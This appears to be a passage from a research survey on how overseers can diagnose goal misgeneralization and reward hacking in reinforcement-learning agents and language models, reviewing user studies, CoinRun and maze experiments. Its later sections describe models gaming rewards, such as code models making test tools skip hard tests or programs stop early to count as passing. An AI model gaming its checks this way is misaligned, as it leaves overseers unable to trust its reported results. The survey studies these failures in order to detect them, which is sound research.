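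The overseer then maps this output in the frames before the paddle meets the ball, once with a blur and once with black squares. Suppose the paddle is bright and the ball is dark in both maps. This fits the claim, but the agent may still be tracking the ball from earlier frames, because it has a memory and the blur affects only the current frame.

A falsifiable claim has to distinguish these possibilities. One such claim is that the agent has learned a fixed series of moves, which is why the paddle is salient and the ball is not, so the agent will move to the usual place even when the ball is heading somewhere else.

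Next, the overseer can change the state of the game by serving the ball at an angle that this opponent never produces. The overseer should do this at the start of a rally and clear the agent's memory, so that the memory matches the screen. Clearing the memory also prevents one altered rally from affecting the next, a problem that Atrey and colleagues warn about with agents of this kind. As a control for unfamiliar images, the overseer changes only the displayed score.

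Finally, the overseer compares where the paddle ends up and how many balls the agent returns in the normal, altered and control rallies. New maps are not enough, because in Amidar the maps barely changed while the agent's performance fell. If the agent moves the paddle to the new spot and returns the unfamiliar serves as often as the usual ones, it is following the ball, and the claim is wrong.

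## What people learn from each kind of explanation

An accurate explanation can still lead an overseer to the wrong conclusion. Only experiments with people can show how often that happens, and the results so far depend heavily on what the researchers asked people to do.

### Spotting a planted fault

Greydanus and colleagues tested people on an agent they had deliberately made faulty. They added "hint" pixels to the top of each game frame to encode an expert agent's most likely action. They then trained an agent to copy the expert from these frames, which it could do by reading the hints and ignoring the game. A control agent received the same training with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game. Both agents scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

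Thirty-one students watched videos of the two agents playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| Hint-reading agent | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

The students also said what they thought each agent mainly relied on. Without the maps, 21 thought the hint-reading agent used the ball. With the maps, 21 named the hint pixels. Since only 18 chose the control agent as more robust, at least three students noticed that the other agent relied on hints but did not conclude that this made it less robust.

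Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some students may have changed their minds because they watched the agents twice. A second group that saw the plain videos both times would have ruled this out. The fault was also unusually easy to see on a map, because nothing in the game happens where the hint pixels are. It would be harder to spot an agent that follows the colour of a goal instead of the goal itself, because the bright patch would fall on the goal, as an overseer would hope.

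### Splitting a value into reward types

A saliency map shows where an agent is sensitive, but not what it expects to gain. Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) developed as an explanation method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, addresses this. Many reward functions are sums of parts that people can name, such as a bonus for landing and a cost for fuel. The method learns a separate value for each reward type c, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total:

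Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

Suppose an agent near a cliff can go left or right to reach a goal and can pick up coins on the way.

| | Goal | Coins | Cliff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 1 | −1 | 6 |
| Right | 7 | 3 | −5 | 5 |
| Left minus right | −1 | −2 | +4 | +1 |

The totals show only that the agent slightly prefers left. The separate values, usually drawn as bars, show that it gives up coins and some of the goal reward to avoid the cliff. When there are many reward types, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 3, so the advantage of 4 from avoiding the cliff is enough by itself.

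Reward decomposition sits between explaining the reward and explaining the policy, because it explains a choice by what the reward function values. Its bars are predictions and can be wrong. An older training method learns each bar as if the agent will then maximise that reward type alone. In a test grid, an agent trained this way stood beside a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the agent's bar for gold still included gold it never went to collect. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead updated every bar on the assumption that the agent would next take the action with the best total. They proved that the bars then converge to the correct values when the agent stores its values in a table.

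The case studies of the bars had no participants. In a game about landing a spacecraft, shaping rewards for speed and distance to the landing pad decided almost every choice, and the crash penalty hardly mattered. Exact potential shaping cannot affect which action is chosen, because it shifts the values of all actions equally. So either the shaping could change which policy was best or the value estimates were wrong, and an overseer would want to know about either problem.

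### Bars, maps, both or neither

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues compared reward bars with saliency maps in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and gave a fuller account in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). None of the 124 participants had taken an AI course. Each saw bars, maps, both or neither while following an agent through a simple battle game. At 14 points, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice along with any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against four correct ideas, including that the agent tries to maximise its score.

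People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Seeing only one explanation did not produce a significant improvement over seeing neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, seeing bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), while the effect of seeing maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. People who saw bars reported more mental demand than people who saw only maps.

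The experiment also had an unintended fault. The bars showed large expected penalties for damaging friendly forts, even for attacks on enemies. The trained agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no alternative, but it had learned its values during training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random to explore. Eight participants noticed the fault, all of whom had seen the bars. But Anderson and colleagues had shown bars to roughly 60 people, so most either missed the fault or did not mention it. The researchers had asked them to describe the agent, not to look for errors.

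### Naming an agent's priorities

A policy summary is a set of clips chosen to show how an agent behaves at important moments. One method, HIGHLIGHTS, selects states where the best action has a much higher Q value than the alternatives. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared such summaries with reward bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four driving agents and three Pac-Man agents with different priorities, and analysed answers from 127 people for driving and 159 for Pac-Man. Participants saw either important or randomly chosen moments, as clips or as still images with bars. For each pair of reward types, they judged whether the agent valued one more, and which, or valued both equally.

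Bars increased the share of correct answers in both games. Showing important moments instead of random ones helped only in Pac-Man, and adding this to the bars brought no significant overall gain. One driving agent was especially hard to interpret because it earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With bars, 55% of people who saw important moments and 44% of those who saw random ones identified its priority. With clips alone, 26% and 18% did, no better than the 33% expected from guessing.

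Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured the bars because it asked about the same reward types that the bars displayed. For Pac-Man, they used the agents' Q values to help decide which answers were correct. They also trained their agents with the older method that Juozapaitis and colleagues had found unreliable. The experiment shows that people can read the bars, but it is weaker evidence that the bars help them predict behaviour.

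Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to identify an agent's overall goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, one each to eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, and lose a life quickly. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions for each type of explanation. In each question, they saw an image from the game with an explanation and chose one of the four goals.

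| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Predicted rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |
| Expected from guessing | 25.0% |

When people saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. SARFA, the saliency method, had done well in Huber and colleagues' tests of whether a map explains an action, so the problem may be what people infer from the maps. A highlighted ghost could be something the agent is trying to eat, avoid or run into. Predicted rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. People identified that goal 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three.

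The most successful explanation was a recording of behaviour, which worked because the four agents behaved differently. In the hint-pixel experiment, the agents looked alike on video, and people needed the map to tell them apart. An overseer should watch the agent first, and examine its internals when the suspected fault would not show in the available behaviour.

People were poor judges of what they had learned. Towers and colleagues found that participants were often overconfident, and that their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. When the explanation described the next action, more confident answers were less accurate. In Septon and colleagues' driving experiment, bars improved people's answers without making them more confident or satisfied.

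Approval is therefore a poor measure of an explanation. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants judged whether written explanations of simulated rescue workers were reasonable and helpful. They also predicted the next move "according to the explanation", which tests whether they understood the text but not whether it is true.

### How much of a reward to explain

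A complete explanation of a reward function can be too much to take in. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), by Sanneman and Shah, compared several ways of explaining reward functions that had different numbers of features. As the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. Direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information increased workload. For complex rewards, grouping related features reduced workload and supported understanding better than any other method except direct information.

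Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, studied how much detail such groupings should keep. Fifty-one people took part in the main experiment, and the researchers excluded six. Every square of a 5-by-5 grid had a reward between −1 and 1, but participants saw only a heat map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. They ranked features by importance and drew the best path they could. The score for a path was

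1 − (best reward − participant's reward) / (best reward − worst reward).

If the best path earns 3, the worst −1 and the participant's 2, the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

The more reward information a map lost, the worse people did. With randomly placed rewards, the correlation between lost information and performance was −0.83 for rankings and −0.68 for paths. With rewards that fell smoothly with distance from one square, the correlations were −0.97 for rankings and −0.63 for paths. More detailed maps clearly increased workload in the random grid (0.53), but the increase in the smooth grid was not significant (0.23).

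In another task, the reward depended on the colours of samples that people collected along a path. Maps that kept more information again improved the rankings, but were not significantly related to the quality of the paths. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) also found that knowing a reward's features and choosing the right behaviour for it are separate parts of understanding it. So an overseer could correctly explain what a reward favours and still fail to predict which behaviour earns the most.

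### Finding and repairing faults

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool that lets people search for clips of an agent's behaviour. In the road-crossing game Frogger, for example, an agent sometimes moved backwards for no apparent reason. A user can search for clips of this happening while the road ahead is clear, then change the query to test a possible cause. Thirteen graduate students tried to find what triggered a faulty agent's behaviour, eight with the tool and five with a fixed summary. The students with the tool did better, and they proposed, tested and rejected their own hypotheses. Testing hypotheses this way is close to an overseer's real work, but the groups were so small that chance could account for much of the difference in results.

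In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), 12 people gave demonstrations to correct a robot's misaligned reward. They worked without guidance, after seeing the robot's behaviour, or with an explanation that pointed them to particular features. Only the explanation improved the reward on average, by 0.021 in normalised reward. The learning algorithm also gave extra weight to the features named in the explanation, so the improvement may reflect that weighting as well as what people learned. Participants reported similar workloads in all three conditions. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the behaviour and two preferred no guidance.

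### Testing whether people can detect a misaligned goal

None of these experiments asked people to discover an unintended objective that isn't apparent from an agent's normal behaviour. Researchers could test this with the grid agents from the first section. They would train some agents to reach the goal and others to reach the corner, then confirm the difference by moving the goal. Participants would see only episodes with the goal in the corner, where both kinds of agent behave alike. The test must include agents trained to reach the goal, because otherwise a participant could get a perfect score by calling every agent faulty.

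The study would need a group that gets no explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), which tested whether people can identify the causes of an agent's failures, gave no explanation to 33 of its 70 participants. The group without explanations should spend as long watching the agents as the others spend on explanations. Another group should see maps from a network with random weights, in case any official-looking map changes people's verdicts.

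Participants should describe the goal in their own words, because a list would spare them the hardest part of an overseer's job, which is thinking of the possible goals. They should then predict where the agent will go after the goal moves. Asking for the next move in an ordinary grid would not distinguish the two kinds of agent, since both make the same move. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that next-move questions can't be used to test any explanation that states the next move.

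Most participants in the larger experiments were students or online volunteers judging agents in small games. The results may not apply to specialists, who know more and can run their own tests, or to anyone checking a language model, which behaves in too many different ways for a person to watch them all. Studies with specialists tend to be small. For instance, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recruited 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions. If each person judged one agent, a study would need about 93 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 70%. A study with fewer specialists would need each of them to judge several agents.

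## Diagnosing goal misgeneralization

The corner-seeking agent in the grid is invented, but researchers have trained agents with the same fault. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations with deep neural networks. The researchers called the fault an objective robustness failure, then renamed it goal misgeneralization in a later version of the paper.

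### A coin that was always at the end

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past enemies and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced the game in 2018, with a fixed reward for collecting the coin and no other reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route.

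Koch and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the end. They then ran it in levels where the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

The agent also ran into some coins by accident, which makes the failure rate hard to interpret. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right, choosing its moves at random. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid hazards. They also saw it jumping against the wall at the end of a level with the coin in view behind it.

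In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible. Their agent's average reward hardly changed, so the agent was not relying on seeing the coin to find it.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Even 2% cut the rate at which agents skipped the coin to roughly a third, and larger shares generally reduced it further. In Shah and colleagues' version, placing the coin randomly within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. The original agents failed because nothing in their training favoured the coin over the end of the level, not because the task was too hard.

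### A sound reward function

An overseer who inspected the reward function would find nothing wrong, because it is the intended one. It gives 1 for touching a coin in the middle of a level and 0 for reaching the end without touching it. Its EPIC distance from the intended reward is therefore 0 under any coverage distribution.

The reward function can still be used to score the agent's behaviour. Koch and colleagues point out that when a reward is misspecified, the unwanted behaviour scores highly, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. The overseer can therefore run the agent in changed levels and add up the original reward. A low score could also mean that the agent has become incompetent, so the overseer has to check that it still gets past the obstacles.

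### The critic and the policy learned different goals

Koch and colleagues also tested what the critic had learned by comparing its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference at any stage.

Gradient maps were less informative. They highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the researchers could not tell from the maps whether the coin also mattered.

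The critic's high value estimate at an end wall is clearly an error when no coin is left in the level, because no policy can earn reward there. The critic may still be predicting correctly when it ignores a coin, because a coin brings no reward if the policy is going to run past it.

The policy and the critic had learned different goals. When Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. They concluded that the policy had learned to move right and the critic to value reaching the wall, although the two networks share their image-processing layers. An overseer who explained only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

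### A reward learned from the same levels

Now suppose that nobody had written the coin rule, and people had compared clips from the training levels instead. A reward model could learn any mixture of the two goals:

r = w · (touches the coin) + (1 − w) · (reaches the end wall),

with w between 0 and 1. In the training levels, the agent does both or neither, so a successful clip totals 1 and a failed one 0 whatever w is. More comparisons from the same levels would therefore not help to determine w. Michaud and colleagues found real reward networks that relied on coincidences like this, such as the score display in Seaquest.

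In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns a reward for flights from a user's past bookings, using the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night. The user's true weights for these are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2. The table shows one of the two past bookings, followed by a new choice made up for illustration.

| Flight | True reward | Learned reward |
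|---|---|---|
| Past booking: cost 7, non-stop, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| Past booking: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past booking: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: cost 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 |

Both rewards rank the chosen flight first, and they also agree on the other past booking. Both times, the user took the only non-stop flight, so the bookings revealed little about the user's preferences on cost or night flights. When both new flights are non-stop, the assistant picks the expensive night flight. Reading the reward would expose the problem here, because a positive weight on cost is obviously wrong, but a neural network has no such list of weights to read.

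Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization because the user's choices were correct and the assistant generalized wrongly from them. However, a policy trained on the learned reward is being trained on a reward that is itself wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a flawed objective and a misgeneralized goal can occur together. The overseer needs to know which part learned the wrong thing, since that determines the repair.

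Armstrong and colleagues showed how to search for the competing rewards deliberately. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm, ACE, then used the recorded images to construct two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for collecting the coin. A person can choose between these after seeing one high-scoring image for each. An agent trained further on the coin reward collected 71.70% of moved coins, and one trained on the average of both rewards collected 65.42%. However, ACE is proprietary, and this test involved only one ambiguity, which the researchers already knew about.

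### Testing the coin and the wall separately

An overseer can use a crossed test to find out which part of a system learned which goal. The test presents the coin without the end wall and the end wall without the coin, and uses scenes with both and with neither as controls.

To test a reward model, the overseer runs it on two cases, one where the agent touches a coin far from the wall and one where it reaches a wall with no coin. In the formula above, the scores are w and 1 − w, which training left undetermined. If both scores are low, the model may respond only when the coin and wall appear together.

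A test of a critic should place the coin directly in the agent's path, so that the policy will collect it whatever its goal. A good critic should then predict a reward.

To test a policy, the overseer should put the coin where the agent won't reach it by running right, such as behind the starting point. Otherwise, the agent will collect coins by accident and hide the result, as happened when a program that only ran right collected more than half the coins. The overseer should also repeat the runs with the coin invisible. Making the wall permeable shows whether the agent is heading for the wall or just moving right.

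Koch and colleagues' experiments already supply most of a crossed test, although their moved-coin levels still had an end wall.

| Part | Coin away from the end wall | End wall without a coin | What it seems to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward function | 1 | 0 | Collecting the coin |
| Critic | No detectable effect of the coin | High value | Reaching the wall |
| Policy | Generally runs past the coin | Runs to the wall, and through it if possible | Moving right |

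They did not train a reward model. If a system has one, the overseer can compare its three learned parts. In the next table, "end" covers both reaching the wall and moving right.

| Reward model | Critic | Policy | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Coin | Coin | The test finds no fault. |
| Coin | End | Coin | The critic is wrong. This matters if the system uses it to choose actions or if training continues. |
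| Coin | Coin or end | End | The policy has misgeneralized. Training on levels with the coin moved should help. |
| End | Coin or end | End | The reward model is wrong, and the policy has the same goal. The reward needs repair before more training. |
| End | Coin or end | Coin | The reward model is wrong, but the policy has not learned its error. More training could teach it. |

The fourth row does not show that the reward model caused the policy's fault. Koch and colleagues' policy learned to run to the right under a correct reward, and this policy might have done the same. Repairing the reward model is necessary but may not fix the policy.

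The order of repairs matters because moving the coin in training helps only if the reward is right in the new levels. A reward model that rewards reaching the wall would give full reward to a policy that runs past the coin. People therefore have to compare clips from levels with the coin moved before the policy trains on those levels.

### Looking inside a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already studied the internal activity of a CoinRun agent. Their agent trained with the coin at the end of every level and failed only about one level in 200. It had five convolutional layers, which process the image in small patches, and the researchers grouped the activity in the third layer into a few recurring patterns. They looked at the image patches that activated each pattern most and found detectors for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and the ends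 of platforms. An interface then showed how much each detected object raised or lowered the critic's estimate.

To check this reading, they edited the network's weights by hand to blind the agent to one type of hazard. If they had identified the detectors correctly, the agent should start to hit that hazard and otherwise play as before. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed by hitting each hazard.

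| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits mostly had the predicted effects, which is much stronger evidence than a map alone. But they did not make the agent completely blind to buzzsaws. When buzzsaws were invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels by hitting one. The edited agent failed this way less often when buzzsaws were visible, so it must have had other ways to detect them.

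The interface also showed coins raising the critic's estimate. In one frame, the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. But when other researchers ran the same published network in levels with the coin moved, the agent ran to the right and collected a coin only when it happened to hit one. Their levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change. An overseer could easily have concluded from the interface that the agent was trying to collect coins.

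The interface may have been right about the training levels. In those levels, seeing a coin means the agent is about to succeed, so the critic should raise its estimate whichever goal the policy has. More generally, even an accurate explanation of the network may not distinguish between goals that coincide in the training situations it was computed on.

To separate the goals, the overseer has to change one without the other, either in the game or inside the network. Hilton and colleagues' two edits concerned hazards. Blinding the agent to coins instead would test its goal, because an agent that was only running right should play as before. If it did, the overseer would still have to rule out a second coin detector, since the buzzsaw edit left one or more buzzsaw detectors working.

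### Varied levels and readable features

Hilton and colleagues also proposed a diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training situations are varied enough at the relevant level of detail. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features were interpretable. The table shows the averaged results.

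| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on only 100 levels can memorise them, and its features tended to focus on irrelevant background objects. An agent trained on more levels has to recognise the obstacles. However, the judgements were subjective, the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

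If this hypothesis is right, it also suggests that interpretation will be weakest at separating features that always occur together in training. CoinRun varies the layout of its levels but always places the coin at the end, so the network can succeed in training without representing the coin separately from the end of the level. The features that an overseer most needs to distinguish would then be the hardest to tell apart.

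### Moving the cheese inside the network

Koch and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these agents, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 area. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

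The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so "its goal is to reach the corner" would be a poor description of its behavior. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent tended to go for the cheese when it was close, so a crossed test on a single maze could have suggested either goal.

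The researchers then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers moved with the cheese.

To test whether these channels mattered, researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the cheese's position, though they seem to carry some other information too.

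The researchers could also redirect the agent by editing one channel. They set one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to a large positive value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

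This experiment found a signal for the intended goal inside a policy that often pursued a different goal. Finding a coin detector or a cheese detector is therefore no evidence that the policy has the right goal. The overseer also has to find out when the signal controls the policy's actions.

Mini and colleagues computed a vector by subtracting the network's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese. Removing this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. With these vectors, the researchers could partly control the agent but could not fully explain how it chooses between its goals.

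### Finding levels that separate the goals

The coin test was easy to design because the researchers already suspected that the agent was pursuing the end of the level. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how training could find levels that expose a wrong goal without anyone naming that goal first. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does badly on the intended one.

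Ordinary training maximises the average return, so levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one have little influence when they are rare. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average return can produce that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the remaining gap to the best possible return.

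Their alternative is minimax regret, in which an adversary chooses the levels where the policy's return falls furthest below the best policy's. If the agent runs past a coin and earns 0 where it could have earned 1, its regret is 1, and the adversary will keep choosing such levels. The researchers proved that a policy within 0.02 of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within 0.02 of the best average return, for any mixture of the available levels. Real adversaries are imperfect, and in grid mazes, regret-based training was more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal.

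The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the levels the adversary finds. If a learned reward gives 1 for reaching the wall, running past the coin to reach it adds no regret, so the adversary's objective doesn't favor levels where the policy does this. This is another reason to test the reward model first.

It would help to know in advance which of several possible goals an agent will learn, but an overseer can't assume that the same type of feature will always determine this. In one of Koch and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, following colour instead of shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a larger study, found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

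Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or one and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. For each agent, they gave every object a score and modelled the agent's choices with the same logistic formula that the Bradley-Terry model uses for people. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects they had not had to choose between before.

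The agents' preferences also depended on the order of training. After training on a second goal, agents kept some preference for the features of the first. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, agents valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. An overseer should therefore include objects from earlier stages of training in the test, even if the current reward does not depend on them. These results come from small mazes, and systems with more varied training may behave differently.

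### Language models and agents

Goal misgeneralization does not require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten worked examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression had two unknown values, which the model had to ask for before answering. When the researchers asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask something before answering". The researchers had no reward function or critic to inspect, and they tested the model by changing the number of unknowns.

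InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained from human rankings, is a less certain case. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it trained mostly on harmless questions, where "be informative" and "be informative unless it would cause harm" lead to the same answers. But the labelers were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer.

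The overseer could separate these explanations by having the reward model score two responses to the same harmful question, a detailed answer and a refusal. If the refusal scores higher but the policy still gives the details, the problem is in the policy. If the detailed answer scores higher, the problem is in the reward model or its labels, and the overseer should check how people ranked such answers.

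Agents that run for a long time can also create new situations themselves. Shah and colleagues trained a grid agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. Tests on episodes this short would not have revealed the problem that appeared in episodes of 200 steps. In those, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes.

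One easy way to check a language agent's goal is to ask the agent. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, gave agents a goal in their instructions and later switched them to a competing one. At the end, the agents' stated goals generally matched their behaviour. When the switch was the only pressure on them, agents that had drifted almost always described a mixture of the two goals. This result is encouraging, but both goals appeared in the agents' instructions, so the agents had words for them. A model may be less able to report a goal it picked up from a coincidence in training.

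*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralization alongside emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on narrow data, such as harmful advice, makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. This data can itself be bad, so a crossed test would have to include the data as well as the trained model.

Developers can also score an agent's intermediate steps with a process reward model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematical reasoning, where someone can check each step by itself. That evidence does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. In CoinRun, a model that scored each jump separately could give every jump a high score even as the agent ran past the coin.

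## Diagnosing reward hacking

Moving the coin revealed the problem in CoinRun because the agent's return fell, but a successful reward hack earns a high return. An overseer who suspects hacking needs evidence other than the reward, and which evidence is useful depends on what the overseer wants to find out.

Suppose a language model is learning to write programs, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever its program passes a set of tests.

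| Question | What answers it | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Can a policy exploit this reward? | An explanation of the reward | A program that stops early, without an error, counts as passing. |
| Did this policy exploit it? | The policy's outputs, judged by something other than the reward | The model's programs stop early and fail any other test. |
| Does the policy aim at the score itself? | A change in what the policy believes about its grader | The model ignores the user's wishes when it believes the grader wants something else. |

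A policy can exploit a reward without aiming at the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to make the testing tool skip difficult tests. This may be a narrow habit that involves no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model that aims only at its score will write honest programs as long as it can find no flaw in the tests.

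### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a reward that a policy could exploit. They call the reward used in training the proxy, and the reward that captures what the designers want the true reward. Write J for a policy's expected return. The proxy is hackable, with respect to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

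J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. One proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, and another counts only the attic.

| Rooms the robot cleans | True reward | Attic-and-bedroom proxy | Attic-only proxy |
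|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The attic-and-bedroom proxy ranks those two policies equally and does not reverse the true order for any choice of rooms.

However, the proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans the attic and bedroom on 60% of days and does nothing on the others. It earns an average of 1.2 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen every day earns only 1 under the proxy but 2 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

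Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of policies includes all stochastic policies, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives all policies the same return. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not avoid the problem.

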